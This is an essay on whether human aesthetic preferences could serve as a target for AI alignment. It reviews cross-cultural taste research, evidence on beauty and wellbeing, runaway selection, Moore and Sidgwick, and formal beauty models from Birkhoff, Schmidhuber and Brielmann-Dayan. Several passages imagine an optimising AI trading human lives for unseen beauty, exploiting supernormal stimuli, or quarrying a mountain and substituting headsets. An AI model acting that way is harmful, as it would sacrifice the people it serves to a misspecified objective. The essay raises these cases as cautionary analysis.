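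The usual proposal about landscapes is that people like open grassland with scattered trees because their ancestors evolved there. In 2010 John Falk and John Balling reported that Nigerians from the rainforest belt preferred photographs of savanna to photographs of rainforest. This is some evidence for the proposal, but savanna photographs are also brighter and more open, and people might like those qualities for other reasons. In the 1990s the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid commissioned polls in about a dozen countries on what people wanted in a painting, and respondents in most of them favored a bluish landscape. The philosopher Arthur Danto suspected that people were describing the pictures on printed calendars. The Yali and Himba results make his explanation more plausible, at least for the preference for blue.

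### Recognising a lullaby and liking it

The best evidence for common features comes from song, but much of it concerns what songs are for. In 2015 the musicologist Patrick Savage and colleagues compared 304 recordings from around the world. No feature appeared in all of them, but many were common in every region, such as a regular beat in groups of two or three. In 2019 the psychologist Samuel Mehr and colleagues found descriptions of song in all 315 societies they examined. They also played recordings from 86 mostly small societies to nearly 30,000 internet users, who had to say whether each was a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song or a love song. The listeners were right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

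This is impressive for 14-second clips in languages that most listeners did not know. But recognising a lullaby is different from finding it beautiful. Slow, soft singing probably calms babies everywhere, which would explain why lullabies sound alike even if people share no standard of beauty. Bruder and colleagues' German listeners agreed only moderately about which lullabies they liked. An AI could therefore learn from world music to compose a lullaby that people everywhere would recognise, and still be unable to predict which of two lullabies they would rather hear.

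### Mountains, Impressionists and pop songs

Taste also changes within a culture while the objects stay the same. In the 1680s the English clergyman Thomas Burnet described mountains as the ruins of a smooth world that Noah's flood had broken, and the poet John Donne had earlier compared them to warts. The critic John Dennis felt both horror and delight when he crossed the Alps in 1688. By 1856 John Ruskin was calling mountains the beginning and the end of all natural scenery. The literary scholar Marjorie Hope Nicolson, who made this change famous in *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory* (1959), attributed it largely to new ideas in theology, science and philosophy. Safer roads presumably also helped by giving travelers less reason to fear mountains.

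The reversal was probably less complete than this suggests. The historian Dawn Hollis has argued that Nicolson exaggerates the earlier dislike, and the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner was already praising mountains in 1541. Chinese painters had made them a main subject centuries earlier. The evidence also comes from people who wrote books, and there is no record of what most shepherds thought of mountains.

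The Impressionists won acceptance within a few decades. When they first exhibited together in Paris in 1874, the critic Louis Leroy joked that unfinished wallpaper was more complete than Monet's painting of a harbour. When the painter Gustave Caillebotte died twenty years later, he left the French state nearly seventy works, mostly by his Impressionist friends. After long negotiations the state accepted only about forty. Many of these now draw crowds at the Musée d'Orsay. Some critics had admired the movement from the start, so this was partly a change in whose opinion prevailed. James Cutting found that repeated viewing could alter students' preferences among Impressionist paintings. He argued that Caillebotte's gift helped to decide which ones became famous, because museums displayed the paintings he left and books then reproduced them. If Cutting is right, a different bequest would have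 given the public somewhat different favourites.

In 2015 Matthias Mauch and colleagues measured the harmony and timbre of about 17,000 recordings from the American singles charts between 1960 and 2010. Styles changed throughout the period, especially quickly around 1964, 1983 and 1991. A model of the hits of 1960 would have been a poor guide to those of 1995, although charts are an imperfect record of taste because people can buy only what musicians and record companies release.

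### How the choice of people and objects biases the results

Samples of internet users probably exaggerate how much humanity agrees. Pombo and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and even Fiala and colleagues' much wider sample included nobody offline. McPherson-McNato and colleagues warn that globalisation could lead cross-cultural studies to overestimate universality, because people will agree about music or images simply because they have adopted the same ones.

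Studies of remote peoples can have the opposite bias and exaggerate differences in taste. Unfamiliar equipment may produce differences that have nothing to do with taste, as Sorokowski and colleagues suspected happened in the Himba study. With a few dozen participants, a weak preference can look like no preference. Researchers also tend to choose the objects from their own culture. The Nicaraguan villagers judged photographs of White women in grey leotards, and the raters in seven countries judged Czechs. People may be less discriminating about unfamiliar things, so a test that used only Hadza faces or Tsimane' songs might make Westerners look indifferent.

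*Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough intervals* reports that culture changes how people rate rough sounds when they think about them, but not their automatic dislike of them. A study that collected only ratings would therefore find more variation between cultures than one that measured automatic reactions. It is not obvious whether an AI should follow the ratings or the automatic reactions.

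### From widely liked features to a universal standard

People in every culture could like symmetry and bright colour and still disagree about which things are beautiful, because they could give the two features different weights. Suppose that one bowl scores 8 for symmetry and 3 for brightness, and another scores 4 and 8. People who count symmetry double prefer the first bowl, by 19 points to 16, while people who count brightness double prefer the second, by 20 to 14. An alignment target would therefore need to specify how much each feature matters, but the cross-cultural studies mostly identify only which features people like.

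The features on the list can also explain very little. In Fiala and colleagues' data, women's faces that were one standard deviation more distinctive than average were rated only about 0.09 standard deviations less attractive, and one standard deviation of extra femininity raised ratings by about 0.07 standard deviations. Raters in different countries agreed about faces far more than these measures can account for, so they must have been responding to other things too. A model that learned directly from their ratings might pick up those other things, which it could not do from the list of universally liked features alone.

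Cultures can share some tastes even though they differ in others. The Tsimane' differ from Americans about consonance, but both dislike harsh, grating sounds. A modest universal target therefore looks possible, though it would consist mostly of things to avoid and would leave an architect or composer with nearly every decision still to make.

### A target fixed in Paris in 1708

In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles published marks out of 20 for more than fifty painters in composition, drawing, colour and expression.

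| Painter | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raphael | 17 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 65 |
| Rubens | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 65 |
| Rembrandt | 15 | 6 | 17 | 12 | 50 |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 37 |
| Caravaggio | 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 28 |

An AI that had adopted these marks as its target would have made many pictures in the style of Raphael and Rubens. It would have treated Caravaggio as a painter with no expression, though many people now admire him above all for his drama. The list includes neither Vermeer nor any artist from outside Europe.

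Yet de Piles was a better guide than this suggests. In 2013 the economist Kathryn Graddy compared his marks with prices and critical opinion from the mid-eighteenth century to the present. Works by the painters he rated higher brought better returns and more acclaim, the kind of endurance that David Hume took as a sign of merit. De Piles's influence on later collectors may explain some of this pattern. An alignment target based on his marks would have worked well for choosing among the old masters he rated, but badly for everything he left out or that did not yet exist.

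An AI that learns its aesthetic preferences from people will learn different ones depending on when and where those people live. An AI trained on the views of educated Englishmen in 1680 might have given little weight to protecting a mountain from quarrying. One trained in Nicaragua would have learned a different ideal of the female body depending on which village its developers visited. An AI trained on today's internet users would likewise learn their preferences.

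A fixed target could also keep people from having the experiences that change their tastes. People came to love the Alps partly by visiting them, and Monet partly by seeing his paintings. If an AI with the majority taste of Paris in 1874 had decided which pictures to make and exhibit, few people would have seen Impressionist paintings often enough to start liking them.

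## Does beauty track human flourishing?

Tastes could differ from place to place and still be good for people everywhere, just as cuisines differ but nearly all nourish. If people live better among things they find beautiful, an AI could help them by following local taste. To test whether they do, researchers first need a measure of living well.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson et al., 2025) surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Its main index averages the answers to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. None mentions beauty. The study's definition of flourishing includes a person's surroundings, so beautiful surroundings could count as part of flourishing. But an AI that maximised the index would have reason to provide them only if they raised the scores.

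*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI aim directly at flourishing, but warns that this could turn into paternalism unless people and communities choose their own idea of a good life. Beauty is easier to measure than flourishing, but whether it would work as a proxy depends on why the two go together.

Suppose people are happier on streets with flower boxes. A researcher who only wants to predict where happy people live can use the boxes as a guide, whatever the reason for the correlation. A city that wants to make people happier needs the boxes to cause some of the happiness, and they may not, since people with money and spare time find it easier to keep flowers. If the city pays landlords for each box, the boxes must also still make people happier when landlords install them for the money. They might not if, for example, landlords put plastic flowers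 across windows that tenants want to open. An AI that pursued beauty for humanity's benefit would need the link between beauty and flourishing to hold under similar pressure.

### Scenic places, health and happiness

Much of the evidence for a correlation between beauty and flourishing comes from England. Visitors to the website Scenic-Or-Not rate photographs from nearly every square kilometre of Great Britain from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic). *Quantifying the Impact of Scenic Environments on Health* (Seresinhe, Preis and Moat, 2015) compared the ratings for 16,907 small areas with residents' reports of their health in the 2011 census. People in less scenic areas reported worse health, even after adjustments for age, gender and several kinds of deprivation, including low income and unemployment. Green space had no clear relation to health across England once the model included the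 scenic ratings, so it did not explain the association. Adding estimates of air pollution shrank the coefficient for scenic ratings from −0.008 to −0.006, so pollution may account for about a quarter of the association. Some of the rest may arise because healthy people find it easier to move to scenic areas.

*Happiness is Greater in More Scenic Locations* (Seresinhe, Preis and colleagues, 2019) addresses part of this problem by comparing each person's happiness reports with one another. It uses 138,407 reports from 15,444 users of Mappiness, an iPhone app that asked people at random moments how happy they felt from 0 to 100. It includes only reports from people who were outdoors or in a vehicle. A cheerful temperament can't explain the results, since it affects all of a person's reports alike. The figures below also adjust for weather, activity, company, time of day, green space and local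 income.

| Difference in circumstances | Change in happiness (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Doing sport or exercise | +7.2 |
| Being with friends | +4.4 |
| Moving from the lowest possible scenic rating to the highest | +2.8 |
| Listening to music | +2.3 |
| Moving from the lowest scenic rating to the top tenth of areas | +1.1 |
| Moving from a built-up place to a natural one | +0.6 |
| Travelling or commuting | −2.2 |

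The highest average for any area was 78% of the way up the scale, so the real range of English scenery corresponds to about 2.2 points. Within built-up places alone, the difference between the two ends of the scale was 2.0 points, which suggests that the effect is not just a liking for countryside. Historic buildings in English towns are as scenic as natural features, according to *The scenicness of historic buildings rivals that of natural features*.

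A correlation this small could still have other causes. Seresinhe and colleagues acknowledge that someone who already feels cheerful may decide to walk by a lake. Even if scenery explains the whole correlation, an AI designed to make people happier would apparently achieve more by organising football matches for them and their friends.

### Experiments with pictures, galleries and vacant lots

If experimenters assign surroundings at random, people's moods can't determine which surroundings they get. Meidenbauer, Stenfors and colleagues (2020) did this with pictures in *The affective benefits of nature exposure*, to test whether nature improves people's mood because it is nature or because people like looking at it. They had 401 people rate 375 images, and from these they built sets of natural and urban scenes that people liked equally. Then they randomly gave each of 615 other people one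 set to look at, and measured mood before and after.

Meidenbauer and colleagues had predicted that pictures of nature would have some extra benefit for mood, but they found none when the nature and urban pictures were equally well liked. How much a person liked the pictures predicted the change in their mood. In a later experiment, ratings of beauty and of liking were nearly identical. *Nature benefits revisited* reports a similar result for the way people walk, which differs between natural and urban images, but not when the images are matched for likeability. This is good evidence that pleasant sights lift mood for a short time, and that personal taste matters.

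Real art also lifts people's mood. Stellar, Priewe and colleagues (2026), in *Viewing art as a pathway to psychological well-being and physical health*, randomly assigned 342 students to one of three twenty-minute activities. Some walked around a museum exhibition of huge, colourful glass sculptures. Others walked around the basement of the psychology building filling in room numbers on a floor plan, and a third group did the same with breaks for two comedy videos. Positive emotion afterwards averaged 3.52 out of 5 in the museum, 2.86 with the videos and 2.71 in the basement alone. Satisfaction with life did not differ significantly between the groups, though answers to that question are supposed to be steady. The results for heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol were inconclusive, partly because the museum group, who waited in a museum lobby while the others waited in a laboratory,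 already had lower levels of both before seeing any art. Comparing the exhibition with a basement also favoured the museum, and some of the benefit may have come from going somewhere interesting.

In *Effect of Greening Vacant Land on Mental Health of Community-Dwelling Adults*, South, Hohl and colleagues (2018) grouped 541 derelict lots in Philadelphia into 110 clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to greening, rubbish removal or no treatment. Greening meant clearing the rubbish, planting grass and a few trees, and putting up a low wooden fence. The analysis covered 342 residents who answered questions before and after.

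Feelings of depression fell by an estimated 41.5% near the greened lots relative to the untreated areas, with a margin of error from 6% to 64%. The raw figures show a smaller difference. The share of residents who reported feeling depressed fell from 15.2% to 10.5% near greened lots and from 11.8% to 8.7% near untreated ones. Rubbish removal alone had no significant effect. The trial is strong evidence that changing a neighbourhood can help its residents, but weaker evidence about beauty, because a greened lot also offers shade, somewhere to sit and a sign that someone is looking after the block.

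A natural experiment in the American Midwest raises the same difficulty. *Associations between Nature Exposure and Health* reports that after an invasive beetle killed more than 100 million ash trees there, people in infested counties had a 41% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Trees cool streets as well as making them beautiful, so replacing the ashes with convincing plastic ones would restore the beauty without the cooling.

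Reviews of many trials are encouraging but seldom isolate the effect of beauty, since gardeners, for example, also get exercise and company. Heinen-Stach, Herbold and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of nature-based interventions on mental health*, found 47 randomised trials of activities such as gardening and walking in nature. Mental health improved significantly more than in the comparison group in 17 of them, but many of the 47 had a moderate to high risk of bias. *Nature-Based Interventions for Individuals with Psychiatric Disorders* pools nine studies and finds a fairly large benefit of 0.71 standard deviations for people with these disorders, though the plausible range is 0.29 to 1.12.

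Research on art has similar gaps. The University of Vienna's *Adding Art to Our Lives Boosts Well-being* describes a review of 38 studies of art viewing, with 6,805 participants, in which the best evidence was for a greater sense of meaning. *Examining the Impact of Art Viewing and Appreciation on Well-being*, a doctoral thesis by the review's lead author, MacKenzie Trupp (2025), explains why such results are hard to interpret. A museum visit also involves walking, conversation and a break from routine, and researchers have not systematically separated these from looking at paintings. The thesis ends with a plan for a clinical trial of beauty appreciation by itself.

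Comparison groups are also often weak. In 78 of the 100 trials in *The effects of the arts and arts therapies on mental health outcomes*, which covers children and young people, the comparison group received only usual care, no treatment or a place on a waiting list. *The impact of arts on prescription on individual health and wellbeing* reports gains of 4 to 8 points from before to after a programme, on a scale where 3 points is a meaningful change. But most participants started with low scores, and some would probably have improved without the programme.

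The benefits look smaller over longer periods. *Does arts and cultural group participation influence subsequent well-being?* estimates that 86.4% of older Japanese adults who joined arts groups were later satisfied with life, compared with 86.0% of those who did not. In England, joining made no detectable difference to life satisfaction, and members later had slightly more symptoms of depression. So there is reasonably good evidence that beauty affects mood, but little that connects it with the other things on VanderWeele and colleagues' list.

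### Health, habitat and runaway taste

Evolution might explain why beauty and welfare would go together. On one account, people find clear skin attractive because it signals health, and find a green valley with a stream beautiful because their ancestors did well in such places. Animals that liked the sight of healthy mates and safe habitats would have left more descendants than those that didn't. If this is right, natural selection has already tested beauty as a proxy for welfare, at least in past conditions.

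The biologist Ronald Fisher described another way for tastes to evolve, which he called a runaway process. It can be illustrated with a bird whose males vary in tail length:

1. Some females happen to prefer longer tails. The preference may have started for a good reason, such as stronger flight, or for none. Both tail length and the preference are partly hereditary.
2. These females mate with long-tailed males. Their chicks tend to inherit genes for both, although only the sons grow the tails and only the daughters do the choosing.
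3. Long-tailed males attract more mates, so genes for long tails spread. Genes for the preference spread with them, because the same birds tend to carry both.
4. More females now prefer long tails, which gives long-tailed males a bigger advantage, and the cycle repeats.
5. It stops when the tails become such a burden that the males' deaths cancel out their success with females, or when the hereditary variation runs out.

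Once the process has started, long tails need not be useful for anything except attracting females. A female who chose a short-tailed male would have short-tailed sons whom few females wanted.

In 1981 the biologist Russell Lande worked out when tails would run away and when they would settle. In his model, selection acts on the tails but not directly on the preference. If G is the hereditary variance in tail length, B is the hereditary covariance between tail length and preferred length, and β is the strength of selection on tails, then in each generation:

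- Change in average tail length = ½Gβ
- Change in average preferred length = ½Bβ

The preference therefore moves B ÷ G times as far as the tails do. Suppose that when tails grow by 10 mm, the preferred length has to rise by 12 mm to make up for the extra deaths. If B ÷ G is 0.8, the preferred length rises by only 8 mm and the tails settle down. If B ÷ G is 1.4, it rises by 14 mm, which is more than enough, so the tails grow again.

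Runaway selection is a problem for the view that stable taste is a sign of value. It could give every female in a species the same strong and lasting preference, yet that preference would not be evidence of what was good for them.

Studies support parts of both accounts. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred flies whose eyes sit on long stalks, selecting only the males for stalk length. After 13 generations, females from the short-stalked line preferred short-stalked males, so the preference had changed along with the trait, as Fisher's account requires. Marion Petrie reported in 1994 that the chicks of peacocks with more elaborate trains grew and survived better, which supports the health-signal account. But Mariko Takahashi and colleagues watched peafowl in Japan for seven years and found no evidence that females preferred such trains. Zofia Prokop and colleagues pooled 90 animal studies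 in 2012 and found that attractiveness runs in families. They found no association between attractiveness and traits such as survival, but some association with physical condition. This favours Fisher's account but doesn't rule out health signals.

The evidence that human beauty signals health is mixed at best. In 1998 the psychologist Michael Kalick and colleagues compared photographs of Americans at 17 with their medical histories. People who saw the photographs expected the attractive teenagers to be healthier, but they were no healthier than the others, either at 17 or later in life.

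The habitat account fits people's liking for savanna and other open scenery, but it doesn't easily explain children's preferences. In 2019 Kimberly Meidenbauer and colleagues reported that children aged 4 to 11 preferred urban scenes to natural ones, and that this preference weakened with age, so if the love of nature is innate, it develops late. Parents also reported fewer attention problems in children with more nature near their homes, so nature may benefit even people who don't find it especially beautiful.

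### Better than the real thing

Even when a preference evolved because it was useful, an animal can respond more strongly to a fake than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which looked little like a gull. The chicks' preference had worked well because nothing in a normal nest resembled the rod.

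In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like a female but much larger. The males ignored real females nearby, and one kept trying while ants attacked him. Being large, brown and shiny had been a good proxy for a mate until beer bottles appeared in the beetles' habitat.

The bottles attracted beetles by accident, but an AI that aimed at what people find beautiful would search for whatever they respond to most. The same danger arises when developers optimise the score a machine gives to pictures. People may be harder to fool than beetles, since they can notice that something is too sweet or too perfect and get tired of it, but this protects them only if the AI takes those reactions into account.

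### When beauty and welfare come apart

Beauty distorts judgements of people. In 1974 the psychologists David Landy and Harold Sigall gave male students an essay to grade, with a photograph of the woman who had supposedly written it. The students gave higher marks if she was attractive, especially when the essay was bad. This attractiveness halo has limits. Alice Eagly and colleagues pooled many such experiments in 1991 and found that people expect attractive people to be much more sociable but hardly any more honest or kind.

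The halo effect can also create a misleading correlation between beauty and flourishing. Attractive people may do better because others favour them. If so, an AI that made everyone more attractive would not give everyone that advantage. For example, if two people apply for one job, one of them will still be rejected even if both become more attractive.

Beautiful objects can hide harm or help to cause it. Some Victorian families papered their children's rooms in a brilliant green that contained arsenic. Leni Riefenstahl used great skill to make Hitler look magnificent in *Triumph of the Will*. Planners expected new cladding on Grenfell Tower in London to improve its appearance and keep the flats warm. In 2017 the cladding spread a kitchen fire up the outside of the building, and 72 people died. The blame lies with those who made, chose and approved the materials, but nobody could have seen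 the danger by judging how the finished tower looked.

Many good things are also invisible or plain. The main result of a vaccination campaign is children who don't fall ill, and a family may be very happy in an ugly flat because it is near the grandparents. National averages don't obviously link beauty to flourishing either. Japan, whose gardens and temples people admire worldwide, had the lowest flourishing score in VanderWeele and colleagues' 22 countries, at 5.89 out of 10, while Indonesia had the highest, at 8.10. Differences in how people answer surveys may explain much of that gap.

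### Moore's two worlds

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought beauty was valuable in itself, not only for what it does to people. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and then the ugliest world possible, "one heap of filth". He thought it was better for the beautiful world to exist, even if nobody could ever see either one.

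Moore was replying to Henry Sidgwick, who held in *The Methods of Ethics* that it would not be rational to aim at natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. Sidgwick thought the only ultimate good was desirable consciousness, by which he meant pleasure. On this view, if no one could ever perceive either one, a sunset would be worth no more than a heap of filth.

Most people probably feel some pull towards Moore's answer, but the feeling is hard to trust because readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them. They then enjoy one and are disgusted by the other, though Moore told them to leave such reactions out. A defender of Moore can reply that people often value things they will never experience, such as their children's happiness after their own death. But the children will experience that happiness, so Sidgwick can accept the example.

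Another difficulty is that Moore defined the beautiful as what it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. This explains why it would be good for someone to see the beautiful world, but not why that world would be good if nobody could see it.

Later in the same book, Moore himself called the value of unseen beauty negligible beside that of being conscious of beauty. He ranked the enjoyment of beautiful objects, along with the pleasures of human company, among the greatest goods. In *Ethics* (1912) he moved still closer to Sidgwick and suggested that nothing could be good in itself unless it included both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

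A small disagreement between philosophers about the value of unseen beauty could make a large difference to what a powerful AI does. If one beautiful, unseen planet is worth a millionth as much as one good human life, beautifying a billion planets would be worth a thousand lives. An AI that simply added up value might let several hundred people die to complete the project. Developers who agreed with Moore would need to limit how much unseen beauty could outweigh. If Sidgwick is right, the project is worth nothing unless someone will see the planets.

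Sidgwick's view carries a different risk. If only the experience matters, a perfect illusion of a mountain is as good as the mountain, and an AI could quarry the mountain and give everyone a headset that simulates it. Moore thought that enjoying a real beautiful thing was better than equally enjoying an imaginary one. An AI that agreed with him about this would have a reason to keep the mountain, even if it gave no weight to beauty that nobody sees.

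## Can beauty be written down as a formula?

An AI would need some way to recognise beauty, whether beauty matters for its own sake or only for the people who see it. It could use human ratings, but these vary between people and periods. A formula might be more stable. If beauty depended on something measurable in the object, such as how orderly a pattern is, an AI could calculate it without asking anyone and would get the same answer everywhere.

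### Order and complexity

The American mathematician George Birkhoff published a well-known early formula for beauty in 1933. *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity* gives it as M = O ÷ C, where M is aesthetic value, O is order and C is complexity. To score a polygon, Birkhoff gave it points for features such as symmetry and divided the total by the number of straight lines that its sides lie on. A square gets 6 points for order and has 4 lines, so it scores 1.5, the highest of the polygons he tried.

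In Birkhoff's formula, complexity reduces beauty. But when the psychologist Hans Eysenck compared the formula's scores with people's judgements, the results suggested that order and complexity both add to beauty. Around 1970 another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, proposed that people like things more as they get more complex, up to a point, and then like them less, which makes an inverted U on a graph. For example, an adult may find a nursery rhyme too simple and an orchestra tuning up too complex.

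Many experiments have found Berlyne's curve, but others have found that liking only rises with complexity, only falls, or is lowest in the middle. *Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016) traces part of this disagreement to averaging. In the study, 30 people saw 144 computer-generated grey patterns for a second each and rated them first for liking and then, in a second round, for complexity. Average liking followed Berlyne's inverted U. But a computer program that sorted the participants by their ratings found two groups with opposite tastes. Liking fell as complexity rose among 20 participants (a correlation of −0.789) and rose among the other 10 (0.874).

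Averaging the ratings of two such groups can produce a curve that fits neither. If two people rate a simple, a middling and a complex pattern at 8, 7 and 2, and a third person rates them at 2, 7 and 8, the averages are 6, 7 and 4. The middling pattern scores highest although it is nobody's favourite. A sorting program of this kind always finds at least two groups, and 30 people is a small sample. But the two slopes are so steep and so different that a single curve describes these participants poorly. A formula that uses only the pattern's features would have difficulty matching both groups' preferences.

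### Beauty as a short description

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber includes the observer in the formula. His theory uses compression, which means describing something exactly in fewer bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Listing the colours of 1,000 black or white tiles one by one takes 1,000 bits, but someone who notices that the tiles alternate can describe them all in a short phrase.

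Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines beauty and interest separately. With L added here as a label for the number of bits, the definitions are:

- O(t) is the observer at time t, including everything it has learned so far about compressing data.
- D is the data, such as a face or a song.
- L(D, O(t)) is the number of bits that the observer needs at that time to encode D.
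- Beauty is B(D, O(t)) = −L(D, O(t)), so fewer bits mean more beauty.
- Interestingness is I(D, O(t)) = ∂B(D, O(t)) ÷ ∂t, the rate at which beauty grows as the observer learns.

The minus sign corrects Schmidhuber's 2008 wording, which says that beauty is "proportional to the number of bits" the observer needs. Taken literally, this would make the messiest things the most beautiful, and learning would make things less interesting. He meant the reverse, since he goes on to call the pattern with the shortest description the most beautiful. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) uses the correct sign, defining beauty as "the negative number of bits".

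Even with the right sign, the equation would make a blank sheet of paper more beautiful than any drawing. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) avoids this by comparing only patterns that the observer already regards as comparable. The theory can then rank two faces or two mathematical proofs, but not a garden against a concert hall. The equation doesn't include this restriction, so anyone who gave it to an AI would have to add the restriction and decide what counts as comparable.

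Faces are Schmidhuber's main example. An observer who has seen many faces can save bits by storing a typical face and then recording only how each new one differs from it. A face close to the typical one needs few extra bits, so it should look more beautiful. Schmidhuber thinks this also explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. The Hadza preferred average-looking faces only among their own people, which fits this account well. But closeness to the average explained little of the variation between real faces in Fiala and colleagues' data.

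The theory also leaves out some of what people call beautiful. Schmidhuber sets aside pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day, or a song that reminds someone of their first kiss, because they depend on rewards other than learning. This is a reasonable way to keep a theory simple, but an AI that followed the formula would give no weight to those pleasures.

### Interest as compression progress

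For Schmidhuber, a thing can be beautiful and boring at once. What an observer enjoys and seeks out is compression progress, the number of bits it saves in describing its past data when it learns a new regularity. In practice the calculation goes in steps:

1. Count the bits that the observer's old method of compression needs for everything it has seen so far.
2. Let the observer learn.
3. Count the bits that its new method needs for the same data.
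4. Subtract the second number from the first. The difference is the reward.

Both counts must use the same data. Otherwise an observer who had only seen more data would seem to have got worse at compressing it.

Suppose a woman looks at 1,000 tiles whose pattern follows a rule she doesn't know. At first she needs 1,000 bits to describe them. Once she works out the rule, she needs only 60 bits, including those for the rule itself. Her reward is the 940 bits she saves. When she comes back the next day, she still needs 60 bits, so she gets no further reward. The total is the same if she works out the rule gradually. If the description shrinks from 1,000 bits to 700, then to 300 and then to 60, the rewards are 300, 400 and 240, which add up to 940.

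The table compares her tiles with two extreme cases. The 20-bit figure for a dark room is invented and represents a description like "black everywhere".

| What the observer sees | Bits before | Bits after | Beauty afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned tiles, as she learns the rule | 1,000 | 60 | −60 | 940 |
| The same tiles the next day | 60 | 60 | −60 | 0 |
| A dark room | 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
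| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

A dark room is boring because the observer can already describe it briefly. White noise, like the static on an old television, is boring because it has no rule to find, so describing it will always take 1,000 bits. Schmidhuber learned from experience to treat noise as boring. In 1990 he rewarded his curious programs for wrong predictions, which encouraged them to seek out noise because nobody can predict it. From 1991 he rewarded improvements in prediction instead.

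The theory explains why people might prefer something between the familiar and the unfamiliar, without assuming an ideal ratio of order to complexity. A listener learns nothing new from a song they have just heard ten times, and may be unable to find any pattern in one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. A song in between offers something new that they can learn. Which songs fall in between depends on the listener. Schmidhuber suggests that Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most people find its structure hard to detect, and that people who have studied it tend to like it more.

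No general method can find the shortest description of every piece of data, so every real observer compresses data imperfectly. For example, someone who doesn't recognise the digits of π can only list them, which takes about 3,300 bits for the first thousand. A short program can produce them all, but counting how often each digit occurs won't reveal it. The same page of digits could therefore be beautiful to someone who recognises π and ugly to someone who doesn't.

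Schmidhuber admitted in 2008 that his evidence was anecdotal. He reported, for example, that people who understand the simple arrangement of circles behind one of his drawings tend to appreciate it more. He also proposed an experiment in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and say how rewarding they found it. If he is right, their pleasure should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish once the predictions are perfect.

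### Ease and learning together

People often return to songs they know by heart, which is hard to explain with a theory in which familiar things give no reward. *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value* (2022), by the psychologist Aenne Brielmann and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, proposes a model that allows for this. The model sums two sources of pleasure, how easily a person takes something in now and how much it helps them take in other things later.

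Brielmann and Dayan (2021) set out the equations in a talk also called *A computational model of aesthetic value*. In words, they are:

- **Immediate reward** is the logarithm of the probability that the observer's current expectations give to the object. Familiar kinds of object score higher.
- **Learning** moves those expectations part of the way towards the object.
- **The value of the observer's state** is the average immediate reward that it can expect from future objects. It falls as current expectations get further from what the observer is likely to meet in the long run. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.
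- **Aesthetic value** combines the immediate reward with the change in the value of the state.

The first term is close to Schmidhuber's measure of beauty, because an efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable things. The second term resembles his compression progress, but Schmidhuber counts the bits saved on past data, and Brielmann and Dayan consider what the observer expects to see in the future.

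A small example shows how the terms interact. Imagine that songs differ only in how jazzy they are. A woman is used to songs with a jazziness of 0, but she has just moved in with a saxophonist and expects to hear songs of around 2 from now on. Assume that both sets of expectations are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, that each song shifts her current expectations by a tenth of the distance, and that learning counts five times as much as ease. Leaving out constants, the scores are:

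| Jazziness of the song | Ease | Learning | Ease + 5 × learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.205 | −1.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.195 | 0.475 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.380 | −0.100 |

She most likes the song at 1, which is new enough for her to learn from and familiar enough to follow. The song at −1 is equally easy for her, but it makes her less ready for life with the saxophonist. If she plays the song at 1 over and over, it becomes easier and she learns less from it, until both terms reach zero. She then likes it less than at first, but still more than the song at −1. If she cared only about ease, she would prefer the song at 0.

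Brielmann and Dayan's simulations reproduce several known effects of familiarity, complexity and symmetry. For example, they match the average beauty ratings from an earlier experiment with simple and complex patterns. A simple version of their model also reproduces the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more as they see it more often, until they get bored. These results are encouraging, but a flexible model can often fit averages that psychologists already know.

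Predicting individuals is harder. Brielmann, Dayan and Max Berentelg asked 59 people to rate 55 computer-blended images of dogs. The model's predictions typically correlated at 0.65 with a person's ratings, while predictions from the average rating correlated at only 0.01. The model had an advantage because the researchers fit its settings to each person. The average may also have done unusually badly because blended dogs look much alike.

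The order of the pictures is a better test of whether learning matters. According to the project's final report, *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (DFG, Germany's main research funder, 2023), the model did best when it received the pictures in the order each person had seen them. It explained about 17% more of the variation than with random orders. Seeing each dog seems to have slightly changed how people felt about the next one, as the theory predicts.

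### Pictures and file sizes

The simplest way to test whether compressible things are beautiful is to save pictures as compressed files and compare the file sizes with people's ratings. File size is a much better measure of how complex a picture looks than of how much people like it. In Güçlütürk and colleagues' experiment, it correlated at 0.946 with average complexity ratings and −0.615 with average liking. Pictures with smaller files were liked more on average, as Schmidhuber's idea predicts, but this result comes mainly from the larger group. The 10 people who preferred complex patterns also preferred those with larger files.

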